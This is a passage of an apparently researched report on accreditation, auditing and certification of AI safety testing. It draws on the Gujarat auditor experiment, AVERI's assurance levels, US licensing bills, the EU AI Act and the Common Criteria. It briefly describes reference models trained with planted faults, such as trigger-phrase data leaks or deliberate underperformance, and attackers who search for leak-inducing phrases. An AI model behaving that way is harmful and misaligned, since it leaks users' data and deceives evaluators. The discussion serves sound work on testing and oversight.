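To accredit a laboratory for safety tests of frontier models, an accreditation body would first have to describe those tests in a *scope*, the list of work that the accreditation covers. An ordinary scope names each method, which would suit AI badly because the Malaysian certificate is valid for five years and a test of hacking ability may be out of date after one year. A flexible scope partly solves this by covering a laboratory's ability to develop and validate new methods within a field. But the assessors would have to understand the field well enough to judge a method that nobody had used before.

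AI testing also lacks the *reference materials* that chemists use. A laboratory that measures lead in water can buy a sample with a certified amount of lead and check that its instruments measure it correctly. A saved copy of an open-weight model could play a similar role in AI if several laboratories had agreed on its score under a fixed protocol. For harder tests, a supplier could train a model with a known fault, such as leaking account numbers whenever an email contains a certain phrase, or deliberately doing badly on chemistry questions. A laboratory that failed to find the fault would learn that its methods can miss it.

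Laboratories also need regular *proficiency tests*, in which an organiser sends everyone the same sample and marks the answers. The usual mark is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. At −3 or 3 and beyond, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

In the AI safety institutes' first joint exercise, for example, Singapore's first score on the school mathematics test was 89.9%, while the American and British scores averaged 95.6%. If an organiser had taken 95.6% as the accepted value and allowed a spread of 1.5 points, Singapore's z would have been −3.8, which is a clear fail.

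The Network's exercises are the closest thing AI has to proficiency testing, but they have no pass mark or fixed schedule, and the participants design them to improve methods, not to grade one another. ISO/IEC 17025 requires comparisons with other laboratories only where they are available and appropriate, so an AI laboratory could get accredited without taking part in one. That would be risky for anyone relying on its results, given the 31-point gap between South Korea's and Singapore's scores for the same agent. The accreditation system already covers organisers of proficiency tests and producers of reference materials, but somebody still has to start offering both for AI.

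### The accreditations so far

As of early December 2026, no accreditation body appears to have accredited a laboratory to run safety tests on frontier models, though some neighbouring fields have made more progress.

On 22 June 2026 the American accreditation body ANAB (2026) announced that it had accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The lab is ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of "physical AI", which includes robots and autonomous vehicles. It inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's Halos technology, as a basis for later certification. The accreditation is good evidence that the inspectors are competent. But NVIDIA owns the lab and wants these systems to succeed, so a buyer might still ask how the inspectors would handle a fault in NVIDIA's own software.

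A day later the Polish institute NASK announced an accreditation for its "ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility". Despite the name, the accreditation covers the security of internet-connected consumer devices, according to NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026). The scope is therefore worth checking when a laboratory advertises itself as an "accredited AI laboratory".

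Testers can also sell their services without accreditation for that particular work, since buyers rarely demand it. Companies can already buy tests of language models. BSI, for instance, offers to measure a company's adapted model against defined criteria, according to its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Accreditation does little to stop a tester from knowingly reporting a false result. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because someone has to repeat the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

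Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking all the required samples at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

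The economists worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. They randomly picked 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the result.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
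- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically within ten days or so.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also measured some of the factories that had stayed in the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne dust and soot, but by the colleges' measurements, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

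Under the new system, the share of such false readings was about 80% lower, at roughly one in twenty, though suspiciously many readings were still just below the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories cut theirs the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found the same improvement. The firms that skewed their reports in favor of paying clients were more truthful about factories that could not dismiss them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people.

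Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With higher pay alone, for example, an auditor could still take bribes.

### How much of this would work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. AI companies have not been shown to buy false reports, and a well-known research group has more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Surat. But the basic arrangement is similar. Developers choose most of their outside testers, and testers' income comes mainly from developers and philanthropy, according to Brundage.

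Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage roughly estimates that a limited outside audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000. If six developers each released four major models a year, auditing every release at the high end of that range would cost $14.4 million a year. That is more than US CAISI's whole budget but very little for the companies, which could pay it through a levy. Insurers could also pay, and they have their own reasons to want accurate audits.

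Random assignment needs a pool of testers to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In frontier AI, Brundage estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time, and many groups specialise. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. If only two groups could do a particular test, the developer would have a fair idea of which to expect, but random assignment would still prevent it from rewarding the more lenient group with more work. The organisers would have to vet both groups for security in advance, because no company will give unvetted testers access to an unreleased model.

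Back-checks are harder for AI systems than for pollution. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants, at the same spot, with the same technology as the auditors. Two honest AI laboratories can get very different scores, so a gap between their results is weak evidence of dishonesty. A back-check would work better if the second laboratory reran a fifth of the test items on the same version of the model with the same software. This would expose invented or careless results, but not a test that was too easy.

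Of these measures, the bonus transfers worst to AI testing. It would pay testers for agreeing with the back-checker, so an institute that spent its time looking for dangers nobody else had thought of would earn less. The bonus might suit routine tests.

AI testers would still depend on developers' goodwill for access, no matter who paid them, whereas a factory in Gujarat risked losing its water and electricity if it failed to submit an audit. Paying testers independently would therefore do more good if the law also required developers to give them access.

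### Europe: the developer finds an evaluator

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has rules about who should test. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must ensure that qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise from academic or professional work and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown that its model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it could not find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

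The second exemption is realistic, since developers can't hire evaluators who don't exist. But it gives them little incentive to search hard. A company that offered evaluators one week, little money and a strict confidentiality clause might find nobody willing, and then claim the exemption. Regulators would need to see the terms it had offered. The developer also picks the evaluator, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment.

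### AVERI's levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that argues for independent audits of frontier developers (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)). It published *Frontier AI Auditing* at the same time, with co-authors from many other organisations. The paper's main proposal is that every audit should state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels":

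| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Spend months gathering direct evidence, and check that the tested system is the one in use | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
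| 3 | Monitor the whole company for years, with full access to models and records | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Assume that the company may cheat, and verify its hardware and records accordingly | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 describes the best of current practice. Brundage recommends Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When the paper appeared, Level 3 was at least very difficult to achieve and Level 4 was infeasible. Brundage includes Level 4 because governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

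The scale would be more precise than the word "audited", which at present could describe anything from a week of prompting a model to a year of work inside the company. It would not measure how safe the company is. A developer could pass a Level 1 audit and fail a Level 2 audit of the same model, because the Level 2 auditors could find a problem in something the Level 1 auditors had not examined.

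Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. At Level 1, auditors mainly disclose their conflicts of interest. At Level 2, staff who move between a developer and an auditor must wait before working on audits of that developer, and audit firms should have several sources of income. At Level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

Auditors that specialize in frontier AI would find it hard to spread their income across enough clients. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor paid equally by five frontier developers, with no other clients, would get 20% from each. Brundage concedes that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also work for other kinds of customers.

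Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The proposal bars only lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company and asks everyone else to disclose theirs. AVERI has a related problem with its own funding, having raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The employees may well want stricter oversight of their employers, as Brundage says, but AVERI would still ask an auditor with such donors to disclose them.

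The paper calls for a body to oversee auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The body would set standards, inspect audits, and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. One way to inspect an audit would be a back-check, in which a second auditor repeats the audit with the same access.

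### Licensed verifiers in the United States

Several American bills would have the government license private testers, which they call independent verification organisations. Unlike accreditation, a licence would be required to do the work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports the idea, arguing that government cannot keep up with the technology and that companies cannot be trusted to assess themselves. The government would therefore set the goals, and competing expert organisations would work out how to check whether they are met.

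The most detailed version of this requirement is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. As drafted in July 2026, it would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was doing enough to prevent catastrophes. It would send each report to the developer and to an under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

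To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan listing the tests and methods it meant to use. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would keep the licence, however, if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. These rules would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, though they might also lead them to protect themselves by attaching a long list of recommendations to every report.

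The standard leaves a lot to judgement. Protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and the developer could choose the one whose approved methods were less demanding. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) records a similar licence in an earlier House discussion draft from June.

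California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One requires a state agency to designate verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and the agency must take the first steps by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

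An early version of Virginia's bill would have required verifiers to get a state licence (Virginia General Assembly, 2026). The version that became law instead ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether licensing was feasible.

Measured against Gujarat, the proposals mostly change who checks the tester and leave the choice of tester alone:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the tester |
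|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Normally the developer | The EU's AI Office, which can evaluate models itself |
| AVERI, Level 3 | Not settled | Anyone but the developer | An oversight body that sees the full reports |
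| FRONTIER Act | The developer, among licensed verifiers | Normally the developer | An under secretary of commerce, who can revoke licences |

### Objections

The objection that auditing costs too much is weak for the largest developers. For a company at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion spent on AI in three years, continuous auditing at $5 million a year would cost 0.15% of that spending. For a start-up, the cost of even a Level 1 audit could determine whether it launches a product at all, as Brundage acknowledges. Most proposals therefore exempt smaller companies, which means they would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

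*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the companies' Frontier Model Forum, makes the related argument that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. That is true, and none of these proposals would let a developer stop testing its own models. But it does mean that money spent on auditors should not come out of the budget for the developer's safety team.

**Capture.** A licensing office may come to serve the industry it oversees, or licensed verifiers that want fewer competitors. Brundage suggests giving outsiders a large share of the seats on the oversight board and letting several governments appoint members. Separating roles also helps, but under the FRONTIER Act a verifier would both propose its own tests and apply them, an overlap similar to the one the Federation of American Scientists criticised in the NSA's role. The under secretary would have to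 approve the verifier's plan first, but this guards against weak tests only if the office has staff who can spot them.

Licensing by individual states creates another difficulty. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. The alliance's objection is reasonable, because a verifier that needed a different licence in each state would face the duplication that accreditation bodies spent decades reducing. California could avoid much of this duplication by accepting accreditation under the ISO standards as evidence of competence.

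The shortage of auditors is probably the most serious objection. Brundage proposes training graduate students and other academics, and pairing specialist groups with large accounting and security firms. Better pay may also help. In both years, more auditors in Gujarat volunteered for the new system than it could use. But Gujarat already had the engineers, and paying them properly was enough to get them to take the samples. Someone who can test a frontier model for deception can usually earn far more by working for its developer.

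The EU's code excuses developers who cannot find an evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act's requirement would start only a year after the government licensed a verifier that could take on a client. Delay is better than forcing thousands of companies to buy audits from firms that cannot do them. If demand for audits exceeds supply, the first sign may be prices below the cost of the work. Regulators in Gujarat could have noticed that factories were buying audits for little more than half of what the sampling cost. An AI regulator could likewise compare an auditor's fee with the cost of the computing and staff time described in the audit report.

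## How test results become a certificate, and how a certificate lapses

A competent laboratory might report that an AI customer-service agent leaked another customer's data twice in 5,000 emails. A company considering buying the agent wants to know whether that is good enough. A certifier answers by comparing the result with a requirement written beforehand. Because AI products change often, the certifier also has to decide how long that answer remains valid.

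### From application to withdrawal

Certifiers take much the same steps for an AI agent as for a coffee maker. Suppose the seller of one of the six agents in the invented memorandum wants a certificate that its agent rarely leaks data:

1. The owner of the certification scheme publishes the requirement, for example that the agent must disclose another customer's data in fewer than 0.1% of its replies to ordinary emails.
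2. The seller applies and identifies the product exactly. This includes the agent's version, the model it runs on, its system prompt (the standing instructions that the seller gives it), its tools and its filters.
3. A laboratory tests the agent, and the certifier collects other evidence, such as records of how the seller approves updates.
4. A reviewer who took no part in the testing looks for gaps. The test emails might all be in English, for instance, although half of the customers write in Spanish.
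5. The certifier decides whether the evidence meets the requirement.
6. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate that names the product, the requirement, the conditions of the test and an end date.
7. The certifier keeps checking the agent for as long as the certificate lasts.
8. If the agent stops meeting the requirement, the certifier suspends the certificate until the seller has fixed the problem. If the seller cannot or will not fix it, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

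Identifying the product is hard because the seller may rent the model from a developer that updates it without notice. Surveillance can be easier than for a coffee maker, because the certifier can open an ordinary account and send the agent 250 test emails a month, or 3,000 a year, instead of visiting a factory. But if the seller changes the agent in June, the year's results combine tests of two different products.

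The European Commission's *Article 44* requires a certifier to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system's certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the certifier sets. The certifier must give reasons, and the company can appeal. If a certifier loses its own official status, the text of the European law on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the national authority three months to report on how this affects the certificates already issued, and allows it to order the certifier to suspend or withdraw some of them.

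### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the agent leaks data in a share p of its replies, and the laboratory sends it n emails that are independent of one another and representative of real ones. The probability of seeing no leak at all is (1 − p)^n. A laboratory that has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline is where

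(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the leak rate is therefore about 1%. To support a claim of under 0.1%, the laboratory needs about 3,000 clean tests, and for under 0.01% it needs about 30,000.

A certifier that insists on a perfect run will reject many good products. An agent that leaks in 0.05% of replies is twice as good as the requirement, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a leak. The certifier can treat such agents more fairly by running more tests and allowing a few failures. All three rules in this table give a product that is exactly at the 0.1% limit a 5% chance of passing:

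| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 31% | 92% |
| 10,500 | 5 | 57% | Over 99% |

The certifier has to choose the rule before testing starts. Otherwise it could run 3,000 tests, see one leak, and decide to continue to 4,750. The certifier also has to count every attempt. An agent at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a seller that quietly retook the test 14 times, perhaps at different laboratories, would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

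The assumptions about the test emails matter as much as the number of emails. If the 3,000 emails are really 30 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the agent handles every rewording the same way, the laboratory has only 30 independent tests and the upper bound rises to about 10%. If the judge model is lenient and misses half of all leaks, the upper bound from 3,000 clean verdicts rises to 0.2%.

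A system can pass a sound test and still fail often if it is used heavily. A company's agent that answers 10,000 emails a day could leak data nearly ten times a day and stay just within a limit of 0.1%.

### Why an attacker breaks the rule

An attacker can choose emails that ordinary customers rarely send. Suppose that one email in a million contains a phrase that makes the agent hand over an account number. A laboratory that samples 3,000 ordinary emails has a 0.3% chance of finding the phrase. An attacker who discovers it can put it in every email and make the agent leak every time. The certified rate was correct for ordinary customers' emails, but it does not apply to this attacker's.

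Automated searches make such discoveries likely, because even a tiny chance of success adds up over thousands of attempts. The attacker can then reuse the email that works, or sell it.

A security certificate therefore needs a different kind of claim, one that describes how much effort the testers put into attacking the system. It might state that four experienced testers, who knew the system prompt, spent 20 working days on the agent and extracted no account numbers. A buyer can use this to judge how much effort an attacker would need, but not to calculate the probability of being successfully attacked. The claim could also become worthless overnight if someone published a new attack method.

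### What existing certificates cover

Most AI certificates on sale, including those for ISO/IEC 42001, concern how a company works. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, runs another such scheme, STAR for AI. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about the security controls on its AI service, and nobody audits the answers, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The company can add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge, for which software scores the answers. The questions come from the Alliance's list of AI controls, version 1.1 of which has 247 control objectives and 320 questions, according to the audit firm Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*.

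Level 2 dates from November 2025, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first organisations to reach it. According to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company then needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, a completed questionnaire and a score from the software. According to its *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), by October 2026 a company could also qualify with a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. A buyer who sees "Level 2" may therefore want to ask which certificate the company holds. Either way, the evidence is mostly about the company's controls, and no outsider has to test the AI service by attacking it.

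South Korea has schemes of both kinds. The Korean Standards Association tests products for its AI+ certificate using a model of AI quality. It gave early certificates to LG CNS and three other companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pyojun Association Holds World's First AI Certification Award Ceremony*. In March 2026 a Samsung service that diagnoses faults in home appliances received both AI+ and a mark from Nemko, a testing company based in Norway. Nemko (2026) reports that the service met the requirements of both schemes.

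Another Korean body, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), awards an "AI trust certification". Digital Today reports that the provincial government of Gyeonggi received one for its AI governance, meaning how it decides to adopt and run AI and who is responsible. TTA judged this against ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on how organisations adopt and use AI, so the certificate is not evidence of whether any chatbot in Gyeonggi gives correct answers.

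TTA also publishes a guidebook for building trustworthy AI, with 67 items to verify. NIST (2024) matched those items with the 72 subcategories of its own framework for managing AI risks. The matching saves work for a company that uses both documents, but it doesn't require anyone in the United States to accept a Korean certificate.

China goes furthest in testing what models write, although the result is a registration, not a certificate. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Under technical rules from February 2024, reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard on the same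 subject took effect in November 2025. Much of the content the rules prohibit is political, so a pass is only partly evidence of safety as other countries define it. The 90% minimum is also lax, since it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, while AILuminate's top grade allows fewer than one.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or police investigations. Most other systems, probably including the retailer's refund agent, can go on sale without one. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the procedure depends on the kind of system.

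For hiring, education, law enforcement and most other sensitive uses, the company that provides the system assesses it alone. The Act calls this internal control. Because it is a first-party assessment, it results in a declaration rather than a certificate.

For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which is a certifier designated by a national government. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

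AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), experts at Germany's accreditation body writing in a personal capacity, criticise this arrangement in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment, and legislators wrote those laws with other dangers in mind. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the classification neglects risks specific to AI, and they doubt that all of the older procedures are suitable for assessing AI. No assessment procedure for the AI Act's requirements currently applies to cars.

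#### Standards, notified bodies and dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. It cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

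CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Only one of them is a harmonised standard under the Act. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted this standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. A provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume the provider meets the matching part of the Act unless they find otherwise.

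EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, which Article 17 of the AI Act requires, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything." The Act sets separate requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and no harmonised standards exist for these yet. If the rules applied today, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body, because none could have applied the full set of standards.

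The designation of notified bodies is also running late. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, estimated in May 2026 that governments could begin designating bodies for the AI Act in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess all the medical AI that requires their assessment. The Omnibus is meant to ease the shortage by letting bodies that already certify other products temporarily assess the AI in those products. It also lists codes for the kinds of AI a body is competent to assess, including one for agents.

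The remaining dates, as of early December 2026, are:

- 2 December 2027, when the rules start to apply to stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education and biometrics;
- 28 January 2028, by which existing notified bodies for other products must have applied for designation under the AI Act;
- 2 August 2028, when the rules start to apply to AI in regulated products;
- 2 August 2030, by which older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply.

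By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for the general-purpose models underneath these systems. It points developers to its code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

#### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Object assessed | Tests of behaviour | Validity | Who recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | None | Three years, with yearly checks | Customers in many countries, if the certifier is accredited |
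| STAR for AI, Level 1 | A company's answers about its security controls | None | None reported | Customers who use the Alliance's registry |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The same answers, plus an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | None required from outsiders | Presumably that of the ISO certificate | Customers who use the Alliance's registry |
| AI+ (South Korea) | A product or service | Yes | None reported | Mainly Korean customers |
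| TTA trust certification, governance category | An organisation's governance of AI | None | None reported | Mainly Korean customers |
| Chinese registration | A public generative AI service | Yes, with at least 1,000 questions | New assessment after important updates | Chinese authorities, who require it |
| EU, internal control | A high-risk system | By the provider | Until a substantial modification | All EU countries |
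| EU, biometrics with a notified body | A system and the provider's quality management | By the provider, and by the notified body if necessary | Up to four years | All EU countries |
| EU, AI in regulated products | The product, including its AI | Depends on the law for the product | Up to five years, if a notified body issues a certificate | All EU countries |

None of these schemes would give the buyer of a customer-service agent the measured failure rate that the invented certificate offers for a named version in a stated use.

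### Which changes void a certificate?

Under the AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

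CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through harder cases. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series to which the paper belongs. In one of its cases, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in its shops. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification, and it then becomes the provider of the changed system, with all of a provider's duties. Smaller changes are less clear:

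| Change | Example | What a certifier would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer one, or retrains it on the past year's applications | Whether accuracy has shifted, including for particular groups of applicants |
| New system prompt or settings | The personnel department lowers the score that an applicant needs to get on the shortlist | Whether the first assessment covered the whole range of settings |
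| New tools | The system can now search the web for information about applicants | Whether the tool creates a new way to fail or to be attacked |
| New safeguards | The vendor replaces the filter on the system's answers | Whether the new filter stops everything that the old one did |
| New use | The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises | Whether the test applicants resembled the new ones |

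EU guidance allows manufacturers of ordinary products to skip tests of anything that a change does not affect. For example, a manufacturer that changes the lid on a coffee maker need not test the cord again. An AI provider can hardly claim that new model weights affect only one behavior, because retraining a model to write better summaries may also make it worse at refusing dangerous requests. A new filter or tool is easier to isolate, though it can still interact with the rest of the system.

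Under the Act, if a system keeps learning in use, changes to it don't count as substantial when the provider expected them and described and assessed them in the first assessment. This is sensible for routine retraining, but CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define that assessment. A plan broad enough to cover "any successor model" would leave the certificate with almost no content.

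#### Triggers and expiry dates

Re-testing after each important change keeps a certificate more current than re-testing on a fixed renewal date. A certificate for a biometric system can last four years, and the developer of its model may release a dozen new models in that time. If the certifier waited for the renewal date, the certificate would cover a version no longer in use for most of those years.

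However, triggers depend on the seller to notice the change, report it and classify it honestly. A seller facing the cost of 3,000 new tests has good reason to call an update minor. A seller may also not know that its supplier has changed the model. The AI Act addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

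Some products also become less safe without being changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it and makes it more accurate. The second system now receives estimates unlike the ones it was tested with, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has changed the second system, so no trigger applies to it. New methods of attack can also make a certified product less secure without any change to the product. If certificates have an expiry date, they lapse in these cases even if nobody reports a problem.

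Certifiers should therefore use both. After any change, the seller could run 300 automated tests, which have a 95% chance of exposing a failure rate of 1%. New weights, new tools or a new use would require the full 3,000. The certificate would expire after a year even if nothing had changed. To detect unreported changes, the certifier could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and system prompt and periodically compare it with that of the version in use.

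Triggers can backfire if they discourage sellers from changing their systems. A seller that finds a security hole should repair it the same day, but it may hesitate if the repair suspends its certificate. The scheme could keep the certificate valid for, say, 30 days after an emergency repair while the laboratory tests the change. The EU's transitional rules have a similar weakness. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for those meant for public authorities. A seller could keep the exemption by leaving an old system unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

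### What happened with IT security products

Since the late 1990s, governments have certified the security of IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards, under a shared scheme called the Common Criteria. ISO and IEC publish its rules as ISO/IEC 15408. The seller describes what the product protects, against which threats and in what surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks these claims, and a national body issues the certificate. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates the depth of the check.

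The Common Criteria treat attackers roughly as an AI certificate would have to. Testers rate an attack by the time, skill, equipment and knowledge of the product it takes, instead of estimating a failure rate. The certificate indicates how strong an attacker the product withstood.

About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates, although only some of them issue any. Recognition at first extended to EAL4, but in 2014 the members cut this to EAL2, unless the product follows a detailed specification that experts from several countries have written for that type of product. They wanted comparable and reproducible results, which were hard to get when each seller wrote its own claims and each laboratory interpreted the rules differently. Members may also refuse a foreign certificate on grounds of national security. AI testers, whose results for the same agent can differ by 31 points,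 will probably agree on narrow specifications before they recognise anything more general.

Sellers have complained about the Common Criteria for most of its history. An evaluation at EAL4 could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, much of it spent on documents written for the evaluators. By the time a product was certified, the seller had often released a newer version. Customers required to buy certified products then had to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest security fixes. The scheme came to distinguish minor changes, which a short report can cover, from major ones, which require a new evaluation. The United States moved to shorter evaluations against fixed specifications, with a target of about six months, which would still be too slow for most AI products.

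Certified products have also turned out to have serious flaws. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in 2002, and Microsoft kept fixing security holes in it for years afterward. The certificate was valid only for well-managed computers whose users were not hostile, conditions that hardly fit a machine on the internet. These conditions were in the full document, but most buyers knew only that Windows had passed.

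A second case is more worrying, because the laboratories had looked for the right kind of flaw and missed it. In 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab showed that someone with physical access to certain Infineon security chips and some laboratory equipment could extract their secret keys. The flaw had been in Infineon's software for 14 years, and about 80 evaluations at the highest levels had not found it. The laboratories specialised in attacks of this kind and were testing a small, stable piece of software. AI evaluators work with much larger systems that nobody fully understands, so they will surely miss things as well.

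### Do certificates create false assurance?

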